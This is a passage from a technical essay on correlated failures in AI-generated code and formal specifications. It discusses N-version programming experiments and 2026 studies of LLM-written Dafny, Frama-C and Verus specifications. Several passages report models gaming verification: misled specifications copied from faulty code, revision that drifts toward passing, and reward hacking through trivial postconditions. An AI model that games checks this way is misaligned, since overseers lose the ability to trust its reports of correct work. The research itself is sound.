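The same math applies to types and specifications if *x* stands for a request instead of an input, and θ(*x*) for the chance that a generator misreads it. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of misreading each of 2% of requests and never misreads the others. It writes a program and a specification for each request.

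| How the generator works | Both misread | Misread programs whose specification is misread too |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with the same reading throughout | 1% of requests | 100% |
| Two separate runs | 0.5% of requests | 50% |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0.01% of requests | 1% |

A separate run can let the user catch half of the misread programs if the specification is strong enough to distinguish the two readings. This is better than a single pass but far short of independence. The right-hand column also shows how someone could underestimate *s*, the chance of a miss in the formula *e* × (1 − *s*). For misreadings, *s* is 50%, because that is how often this generator misreads a request it has already misread once. Using the generator's overall misreading rate would give only 1%.

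A second run helps less when the model nearly always interprets a request the same way. Lahiri gave the keep-one program as a typical AI answer to "remove duplicates". If 95% of runs follow that reading and the user wanted the other one, two runs will both be wrong about 90% of the time and will disagree only 9.5% of the time. Rerunning a model therefore tends to reveal requests that it interprets inconsistently, but seldom those that it consistently gets wrong.

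The analogy with N-version programming is loose. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that models of N-version programming describe versions that teams develop "in rigorous isolation". A generator that adds types after reading the code is not isolated from it, so its errors will be closer to those of a generator that writes the code and types in a single pass.

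Types also contain much less information than programs do. The signature of `remove_duplicates` fits both readings, so a type can fail to catch an error in the code even when the type doesn't contain that error itself. The two formulas don't account for this.

However, some requests have several wrong readings, and a specification based on one may reject a program based on another. Eckhardt and Lee count every input on which both versions fail, even if their outputs differ, so E[θ²] can overstate how many errors a comparison would miss.

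Finally, writing a specification is a different task from writing a program, even for the same model. Stating what must be true of the output may reveal an ambiguity that writing a loop would not. The covariance formula would then be the right one, with a different θ for each task. The experiments below compare programs with programs, so they provide only indirect evidence about this.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

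Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

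The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Each student got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

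Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults in the experiment appeared in two or more programs, and the programmers' different backgrounds didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other students also made.

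In one shared fault, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers to only six significant digits, so the two comparisons gave different answers in borderline cases. Another shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle at the middle point can be either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points, and more than one student handled only one case. Pascal's compiler checks types, but it accepted the cosine comparison because cosines and angles are both real numbers.

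Knight and Leveson suggest that programs may share errors because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They don't blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. They also hypothesize that compilers and tests catch most of the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones behind. If so, a type checker will improve a set of generated programs and also make their remaining errors more alike.

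Some critics of the experiment objected that its programmers were students, not professional developers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded to proponents of N-version programming who they believed had misdescribed the work.

Bishop raises a more specific concern, which he calls error masking. Many of the launch conditions hold if at least one set of points meets them, so a program that evaluates one set wrongly still gives the right answer whenever another set meets the condition. The error shows only on inputs where no other set meets it. Because all the programs receive the same inputs, two unrelated faults can cause failures on the same ones. Bishop estimates that masking could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent in this task, so it might account for much of the tenfold excess.

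But masking can't fully explain shared failures. Bishop also describes a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program in which there was little room for masking. The versions contained many nearly identical faults, mostly because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. On average, voting among three versions reduced the failure rate only by a factor of four compared with a single version.

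### The same specification, given to AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI. They used five coding tools with 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. (The paper says that 24 of the 27 programs in the original experiment failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.)

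On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115.36 times expected if they failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the other 21, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Changing the tool or the language made little difference. Among the programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool had identical failures, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. For pairs written in different languages, the share was also 55%.

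Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the two circles are very different in size. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake will wrongly conclude that the points don't fit.

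Both calculations take the same coordinates and return a boolean, so even Rust's strict compiler accepted the mistake.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems doubtful for the circle mistake. The original specification, which Knight and Leveson reprint, requires three points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which has only one reasonable reading. The programmers seem to have shared a misconception about geometry. Ron and colleagues' explanation is more plausible for two conditions about angles, where the specification doesn't determine which of two formulas to use. The formulas are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the program rounds its numbers.

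With majority voting, the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. A random group of three includes at least two of those eighteen 31% of the time. If all eighteen failed on the same 419 inputs, the average group would fail 131 times, almost exactly what Ron and colleagues measured. So the results look much like the Eckhardt–Lee model with a θ of 18/48, or about 0.38, on a few hundred hard inputs.

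None of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. For this task, choosing Codex would have worked better than an average vote. But this is only one task, and its specification has been public since the 1980s, so it may have been in the models' training data.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested many more tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nogueira and two of the co-authors had also carried out *Unreliable in Practice?*, the study of programs that did not compile or crashed. For each problem, each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of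 solutions that failed three basic tests, just as an N-version project would reject versions that obviously didn't work.

The remaining solutions often failed the same tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 71.8% did.

To find out how much this correlation matters, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and calculated what they call redundancy effectiveness:

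$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability with voting} - \text{average reliability of the members}}{\text{reliability under independence} - \text{average reliability of the members}}.$$

Reliability here is the share of problems for which a program, or a group of programs that votes, passes every test. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if the programs' errors were independent, and 0 means that voting doesn't improve it at all.

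| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Running the same model again was the least effective way to vary the programs. Changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Using different models helped most, especially with a well-chosen pair. Groups that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five.

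Even so, no combination of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

The stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so a different model may be useful for checking their code. But separate runs of one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, particularly in edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the simple errors that weaker models make but repeat errors of their own.

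The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that test results can make programs look more different than they are. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions examined failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A flaw like this is a misunderstanding of the problem, so it could easily affect a specification as well as a program.

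The calculation of how well voting would work if errors were independent assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. Some of the measured correlation therefore reflects differences in difficulty, which is also how the Eckhardt–Lee model explains shared failures. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, and current ones are stronger still, so the gap between actual and calculated voting performance could be different for them.

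Contest problems have precise statements with one correct behavior, and Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence. Everyday requests are vaguer, so generators have more opportunities to misread them, either in the same way or in different ways that a comparison can reveal.

### Is a second version still worth having?

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are not independent enough for it. Their results are compatible, since both studies found many more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent, and both found that a vote was more reliable than an average single program. But Ron and colleagues emphasize the comparison with an average program, while Nogueira and colleagues also compare voting with the best model.

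A vote that includes weaker models may waste money if the user already knows which model is best for the task. Most users don't know this in advance, so for them a second version is a kind of insurance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make this argument about human teams, whose work varies a lot in quality. They knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that had used diverse versions, but they found too little public data to tell whether those systems were more reliable than others that had cost as much to build.

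Knight and Leveson say their result means that nobody should calculate the reliability of a group of versions by multiplying the failure rates of its members, not that N-version programming doesn't work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability that life-critical software requires. Likewise, two AI models with error rates of 1% each can't be assumed to have a combined error rate of 0.01%, because their errors may not be independent.

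Comparing versions can also be more useful than voting on them. Bishop describes an experiment in which engineers ran three versions of a reactor protection program against each other and investigated every disagreement. They found 31 of 33 faults. In a similar test with some of the Knight and Leveson programs, a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted it, and 18 of 27 faults met that criterion. Bishop thinks this difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. If two of three versions share a fault, a vote rejects the correct one, but an engineer who investigates the disagreement can discover the fault.

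A separately written specification is useful as a check on the code because, when the two disagree, there is no majority vote to hide the problem and somebody has to find out which is wrong. The benefit disappears if an agent resolves the disagreement by changing the specification to match the code.

### Faults in the request

In the experiments with the launch program and the contest problems, the researchers judged each version against its specification. But a specification can also be wrong, in which case all the versions that follow it correctly will agree with one another and share its error.

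Suppose a user asks for a function that removes repeated email addresses from a mailing list and says that two addresses are the same only if they match exactly. The user has forgotten that some customers typed their address with capital letters once and without them another time. Ten generators could each write a program that correctly follows the request, and all ten programs would leave both Ana@example.com and ana@example.com in the list. A postcondition written from the request would accept that result. If failure is judged by what the user needs, θ is 1 for lists like this, so a second version is certain to fail whenever the first does.

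More versions would provide more evidence that the programs satisfy the request, but no evidence that the request correctly describes what the user needs. Bishop describes the danger of relying too much on diverse software as "high conformity to the wrong specification". For the same reason, running several proof checkers on one proof can expose a bug in a checker, but not a mistake in the statement of the theorem.

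An ambiguous request is different because readers may not all interpret it the same way. Bishop describes the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the researchers tested the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two, so comparing the three programs exposed all of them. If all three teams had resolved an ambiguity in the same wrong way, the comparison would have missed the fault. A user who asks several AI models to write `remove_duplicates` may get versions that all share the same wrong interpretation, which comparing them would not reveal.

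Documents other than the request can also cause versions to share faults. When researchers later repeated the reactor experiment, they discovered that the original project's supposedly perfect programs shared a fault. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it. Similarly, if several coding agents revise their programs until they pass the same faulty test, the programs will agree on the wrong behavior.

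One response is to have people write two specifications independently and compare them before anyone writes a program. Knight and Leveson describe a project that did this, using mathematical techniques to check whether two formal specifications were consistent. They contrast it with an experiment in which one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, and call its independence "syntactic only". A model does much the same as that person when it translates its own reading of a request into a TypeScript signature, a Python assertion and a Dafny contract. Even two independent authors can't correct a mistake in the request if the request is all they have to work from.

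Human programmers can also discover such mistakes by asking questions. Students in the Knight and Leveson experiment emailed theirs, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction. In the NASA experiment with the navigation program, the teams asked an average of 150 questions each. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between the programmers and the system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defense against errors in the requirements. A user who asks one model for the code and another for the specification faces the same trade-off. Keeping the two models apart makes their errors less alike, but neither can correct a mistake in the request without querying the user.

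## Specifications generated together with the code

As the `remove_duplicates` example showed, a postcondition can catch a misreading that a type signature would miss, unless the postcondition is too loose or contains the same misreading. Several studies from 2026 measured how often generated specifications are correct. In some of them, AI wrote the code, the specification and the proof.

### What a program verifier proves

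This Dafny function returns the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> best >= a[i]
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && best == a[i]
{
  best := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> best >= a[i]
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && best == a[i]
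  {
    if a[k] > best { best := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which callers have to meet. It requires the array to contain at least one number, because an empty array has no largest number. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. They require the result to be at least as large as every number in the array and to be one of those numbers.

The verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. Loops make this difficult because they can repeat any number of times. A loop invariant is a statement that is true each time the program is about to start or leave the loop. The invariants here amount to "`best` is the largest of the first `k` numbers", and the verifier uses them in a proof by induction:

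1. The invariants hold when the program reaches the loop, because `best` is `a[0]` and `k` is 1.
2. If they hold before one repetition, they still hold after it.
3. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the array, so `best` is the largest number in all of it.

The verifier also checks that the loop ends and that the program never reads outside the array.

A proof can fail even when the code is correct. Without the last invariant, the verifier could not prove that the function returns one of the numbers, even though it does. The verifier can also run out of time.

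A generator can write the postcondition from the request alone, but the invariants describe a particular loop, so it has to know the code to write them. It therefore has a good reason to read the code first, but it may then copy the code's mistakes into the specification.

Suppose the code starts with `best` at 0 instead of `a[0]` and compares it with every number. It then returns 0 for [-5, -3], when the right answer is -3. Whether the verifier can catch this depends on the postcondition:

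| Postcondition | Can the faulty code satisfy it? | Kind of specification |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least as large as every number, and is one of them | No | Faithful |
| The result is at least as large as every number | Yes | Weak |
| The result is the largest number, or 0 if all of them are negative | Yes | Misled |

A faithful specification accepts exactly the behavior that the user asked for, while a misled one describes the faulty code instead of the request.

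### Specifications for correct programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* provides the most direct measurements of weak and misled specifications. It used 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote specifications for them with reasoning turned off, and the Frama-C verifier had 30 seconds to prove each one.

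For the correct programs, the researchers varied what the models saw:

| What the model saw | Verified, all three models | Verified, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 22.73% | 36.6% |
| The request and the code | 18.47% | 25.2% |
| The request and the function's signature | 9.27% | 10.4% |

Loops were the main difficulty. When the models saw only the code, about 61% of their specifications for programs without loops passed verification, compared with 18% for programs with single loops and 5% for those with nested loops.

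Adding the request lowered the success rate, and one of the contest problems shows why. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus of order *n*. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each larger rhombus adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The program correctly returns $2n(n-1)+1$.

When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal $2n(n-1)+1$. Frama-C proved this immediately, since the code and the postcondition contain the same formula. When GPT-5.5 also saw the request, it followed the definition there and required the result to equal $r(n)$, where

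$$r(1) = 1, \qquad r(n) = r(n-1) + 4(n-1).$$

The two formulas agree, but proving it takes induction. If $r(n-1) = 2(n-1)(n-2)+1$, then adding $4(n-1)$ gives $2n(n-1)+1$. Frama-C did not find this proof on its own, so the specification failed.

The failed specification is the better check because it comes from the request, not the code. A high verification rate can therefore be a sign that a generator is copying the code into its specifications.

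### Specifications for faulty programs

For the 903 faulty programs, the models saw both the request and the code, and nobody told them that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should fail verification here, because the program doesn't do what the request asks. These were the results:

| Specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so verification failed | 222 | 235 | 219 |
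| Unfaithful, but verification still failed | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled, so the faulty program passed | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak, so the faulty program passed | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Valid, but not classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. All three wrote more misled specifications than weak ones, and GPT-5.5 wrote more than four times as many. So when a faulty program passed, it was usually because the model had copied the program's behavior into the specification, not because the specification required too little.

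Passing was still useful evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the correct programs passed, but only 3.7% of the faulty ones did. In a batch with equal numbers of both, about 87% of the programs that passed would be correct. The figure would be 67% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 61% for GPT-5.4-mini. But failing was only weak evidence that a program was faulty, because about three quarters of the correct programs failed with GPT-5.5's specifications.

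Passing a check is probably weaker evidence that code is correct when the same model wrote both the code and the specification. People wrote the programs in this study, so a model could copy an error from the code into the specification, but its own misreading of the request had not affected the code. When one model writes both, it can still copy errors from the code, and it can also misread the request and make the same mistake in both.

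The study also tested HoarePrompt, in which a model describes a program's state at each step in ordinary English and then judges whether the program meets the request. Using this method on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half the programs in a batch were correct, about 93% of those it accepted would be correct. For these programs, the informal judgement was better evidence of correctness than a formal proof against a generated specification, and it rejected far fewer correct programs.

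### How reliable the labels are

The researchers classified the specifications automatically. They turned each one into checks that run alongside the program, then ran the program on up to 40 contest tests, starting with those it was known to fail. A specification that had failed verification counted as faithful if it accepted fewer than 60% of the wrong results. This standard is lenient, and it doesn't penalise a specification for also rejecting right results.

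However, many valid specifications were too complex for these checks, including 42% of those from GPT-5.5, and some of them may have been faithful. The researchers also classified 150 specifications by hand and found 41 faithful, compared with 29 under the automatic rule. The two methods agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

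The distinction between weak and misled specifications is less reliable. Under the published rule, a specification that let a faulty program pass counts as misled if the runtime checks rejected more than 40% of the wrong results or more than 10% of the right ones. But a specification that describes the faulty code should accept everything the code does, so the rule would label it weak rather than misled. The hand-assigned labels are better evidence, and they also include more misled specifications (48) than weak ones (27).

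### Repairing the specification

The researchers then tried to keep the models closer to the request with a workflow called RULER. The model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the request alone. It then sees the code, writes a full specification and revises it over several rounds using the verifier's errors. An AI judge decides when to stop. It can stop even if verification has failed, because a faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

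Starting from the request made little difference by itself. Summed over the three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680, and the number of verified specifications for correct programs fell from 277 to 248. After the revision rounds, the totals were 799 and 364.

For GPT-5.5, however, revision reduced the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 256 to 251. Its results were best after one round and then got worse. The researchers suggest later rounds may have moved specifications towards the faulty code. As with type errors, revising until the check passes can remove the disagreement that would have exposed a fault.

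### Real bugs in Java projects

In an early study, Endres and colleagues had AI models write postconditions for code in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, the postconditions caught one in eight bugs, including some missed by Daikon, a tool that infers contracts from program runs.

The models in that experiment date from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. People had written the code, as with the C programs, so the result shows that a model's postconditions can catch human mistakes, but not that they can catch mistakes in code the same model wrote.

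### Generating code, specification and proof

In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), models had to write all three for 1,006 contest problems, using Rust for the code and Verus for the specification and proof. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of the ten models tested. These are its success rates with one attempt at each task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.5% |
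| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof, given a correct specification and correct code | 13.8% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.8% |

The gap between code and specifications was even wider for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote correct code for 95.4% of the problems and correct specifications for 27.2%.

Proofs were the main obstacle in May 2026. Within months, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the VeriContest benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It worked in the proof language Lean instead of Verus and could revise its proofs. The model used the benchmark's expert-reviewed specifications, so this result doesn't show that it could have written them itself.

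Other studies focused on the specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for 581 contest problems against hidden examples, including inputs that human competitors designed to break each other's programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used 161 short functions adapted from HumanEval, with specifications in Lean. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects.

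| Study | Best or only model | Faithful specifications | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% or 97.5%, depending on the prompt | The model, with the researchers inspecting its work |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | Hidden tests |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | Tests and proofs, with people deciding cases these could not settle |
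| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% to 61.4%, depending on the verifier | Three AI auditors |

The models, languages and standards differ, so the table isn't a ranking. It suggests, though, that short, self-contained functions are much easier to specify than changes to a large project. For short functions, *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports specifications and proofs for all 164 HumanEval tasks, although people guided the development and an AI audit judged the results.

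Low scores can also make specifications look worse than they are. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, the best model from late 2025 scored only 28.05% on HumanEval, in a test that required models to prove that each specification accepted the right answers. With specifications written by experts, the best model completed the proofs for only 30.5%, so the low scores probably came more from failed proofs than from bad specifications.

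Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuxSpec*, trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to write Lean specifications. Training raised the share of contest problems that the model specified acceptably within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3%, according to tests and AI judges.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

People also write faulty specifications, and a proof often fails to expose the errors. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in the benchmark they used, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Depending on the model, the agents still proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications, and they did so more often when the error made a specification weaker.

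Weak specifications can be hard to spot by reading. In one *VeriContest* problem, a program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return -1 for both if the number is missing. The original postcondition accepted [-9, -8] because it did not rule out other negative positions. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions in their benchmark by testing them against wrong outputs, and corrected them.

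Lahiri describes a similar case, a GPT-4 specification for finding the elements two arrays share. It requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repeats, but it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. An empty list therefore satisfies the specification, which expert reviewers had labeled "strong".

Rewarding a model for passing verification may encourage it to exploit such gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a Dafny task whose postcondition required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned the same number could earn the full reward. A model that also writes the specification can pass even more easily by writing one that requires nothing of the code. For this reason, *SpecRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write specifications, gives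 no reward for clauses such as `ensures true`.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with machine-checked proofs. The software's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, still had a defect because a specification did not match the published standard. The project used standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications to catch errors that the proofs missed.

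### When one agent writes the code and the specification

*SWE-Proof* comes closest to measuring whether an agent can check its own work this way. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification, as judged by hidden tests. The researchers then told it to write a specification and verify its code against it before submitting. In a separate condition, they gave it a correct specification. They repeated both with three verification systems:

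| Specification | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Correct one supplied | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

The agent gained essentially nothing from checking its code against its own specification, but a correct specification helped a lot. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change. With only that information, the agent resolved 88.2% of the issues, so the rest of the specification added about seven percentage points.

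In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundaries from too few points. The correct specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its sides to touch a point. As with the two `ensures` lines of `Largest`, both conditions are necessary. Without the second, any box large enough to contain the points would satisfy the specification.

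The agent's own specifications usually failed in a different way, by leaving out functions that the fix also had to change. They were mostly right about the functions they covered, but a verifier can't report errors in behavior that a specification leaves out. The auditors found such omissions in 42.5% of the specifications that the agent wrote when specification was its only task.

When the agent wrote both the code and the specification, flaws in the two also tended to occur together. Auditors who had not seen the code rejected 92.3% of the specifications for issues the agent failed to resolve, compared with 50.5% for issues it resolved. If errors in the code and the specification were independent, these figures would be about the same. Some of the gap could arise because the agent used good specifications to find and fix its mistakes, leaving mostly bad specifications among the unresolved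 issues. But the agent resolved no more issues with its own specifications than without them, so this probably explains little of the gap. It seems more likely that some issues were hard both to fix and to specify, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

However, a model that writes a wrong specification may still write correct code. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, Agarwal and colleagues found that the same model could write a correct Python program for 153. In those cases, comparing the code with the specification could reveal the specification's error, unless the specification was merely too weak, because correct code would still satisfy it. The study doesn't report whether the code and specification contained the same mistake in the other 34 cases.

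In *AuxSpec*, the system wrote two postconditions for each problem, one for proofs and one that could run on test cases, and the researchers proved them equivalent. Experts reviewed 300 of these problems and found nine in which both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem. All nine had already passed the test cases and the AI judges.

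## Checking a generated specification with readers who see different things

In *SWE-Proof*, an agent gained essentially nothing from checking its code against a specification it had written itself. A tool can make such a check more independent, without involving a person, by limiting what each model sees. For example, a model can describe what a specification requires without seeing the request, which keeps it from assuming that the two match.

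Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how much the result changes when models each read the source text instead of sharing a list extracted from it. One model turned the entry criteria for a clinical trial, such as age limits, into a Dafny specification. Another wrote a method that decided whether a patient was eligible, and Dafny checked the method against the specification. When both models received the same list of criteria, 50 of 52 methods passed on the first attempt. When each model read the trial's text itself, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself on only 54 of 91 documents, or 59%. The high pass rate with the shared list was therefore poor evidence that the text had been read correctly.

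Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, because Maji asked one model to read the text literally and the other to infer what the trial required. The study also had no answer key, so a disagreement doesn't show which reading was wrong. Agreement fell from 79% for documents with up to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more, so a check like this could flag a lot of disagreements on long requests.

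Even a small leak from the specification to the models writing the methods can defeat the check. These models had the name of the specification's main function but not its contents. For one trial, GPT-4.1-nano found no numerical limits in the text and wrote a method that only called this function. Dafny was then comparing the specification with itself, so it accepted the method.

### Clover's six checks

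*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that compares a program's code, contract and docstring, which is a description in English. Dafny checks the code against the contract. In each of the other five checks, Clover gives GPT-4 one of the three, has it write another from it, and compares the new version with the original. A program has to pass all six checks.

| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares the versions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
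|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Dafny checks the code against the contract | 100% | 0% |
| Contract | Code | Runs both on five inputs | 88% | 55% |
| Docstring | Contract | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent | 85% | 100% |
| Contract | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether they match | 100% | 70% |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether they match | 97% | 72% |
| Docstring | Code | Runs both on five inputs | 82% | 97% |

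The correct programs are 60 textbook exercises, and the figures are for one attempt at each check. For the last column, the researchers changed each program's code and contract together, so that they still matched each other but not the docstring. A generator that misreads a request and writes both the code and the contract produces the same kind of mismatch.

Dafny's own check accepted all of these programs. In the most effective check, GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring alone. GPT-4 had not seen the faulty contract, so it couldn't copy that contract's error. Dafny can also compare two contracts much more strictly than a model can compare two English texts. When GPT-4 compared docstrings, it usually noticed contradictions but often missed omissions.

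Clover accepted 75% of the correct programs, or 87% when each check had ten attempts. It accepted none of the 240 incorrect variants, which included programs with only the docstring changed, only the contract weakened, or both weakened. Of the 33 programs it could handle from an outside dataset, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty.

The six checks are not independent. If they were, only about 59% of the correct programs would have passed all of them, but easy programs tended to pass every check. Similarly, some errors may be hard for every check to catch.

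The researchers also planted the errors themselves, so GPT-4 had no particular tendency to repeat them. If GPT-4 had misread a docstring when writing the original code, it could easily misread it the same way when writing the new contract. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case missing from the docstring, the contract and the code. Such an omission is more likely if the generator also writes the docstring, so using the user's own request as the docstring is safer.

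### Why all 182 unfaithful specifications verify

The 182 Dafny cases that Amster and colleagues used to test claimcheck come from the data released with Clover. One of the programs swaps two integers. In this table, *X* and *Y* are the original values and *x* and *y* are the results:

| What changed | Request | Contract | Code | Cases of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swap two integers | *x* = *Y* and *y* = *X* | Swaps them | |
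| Request | Assign the second integer to the first | *x* = *Y* and *y* = *X* | Swaps them | 62 |
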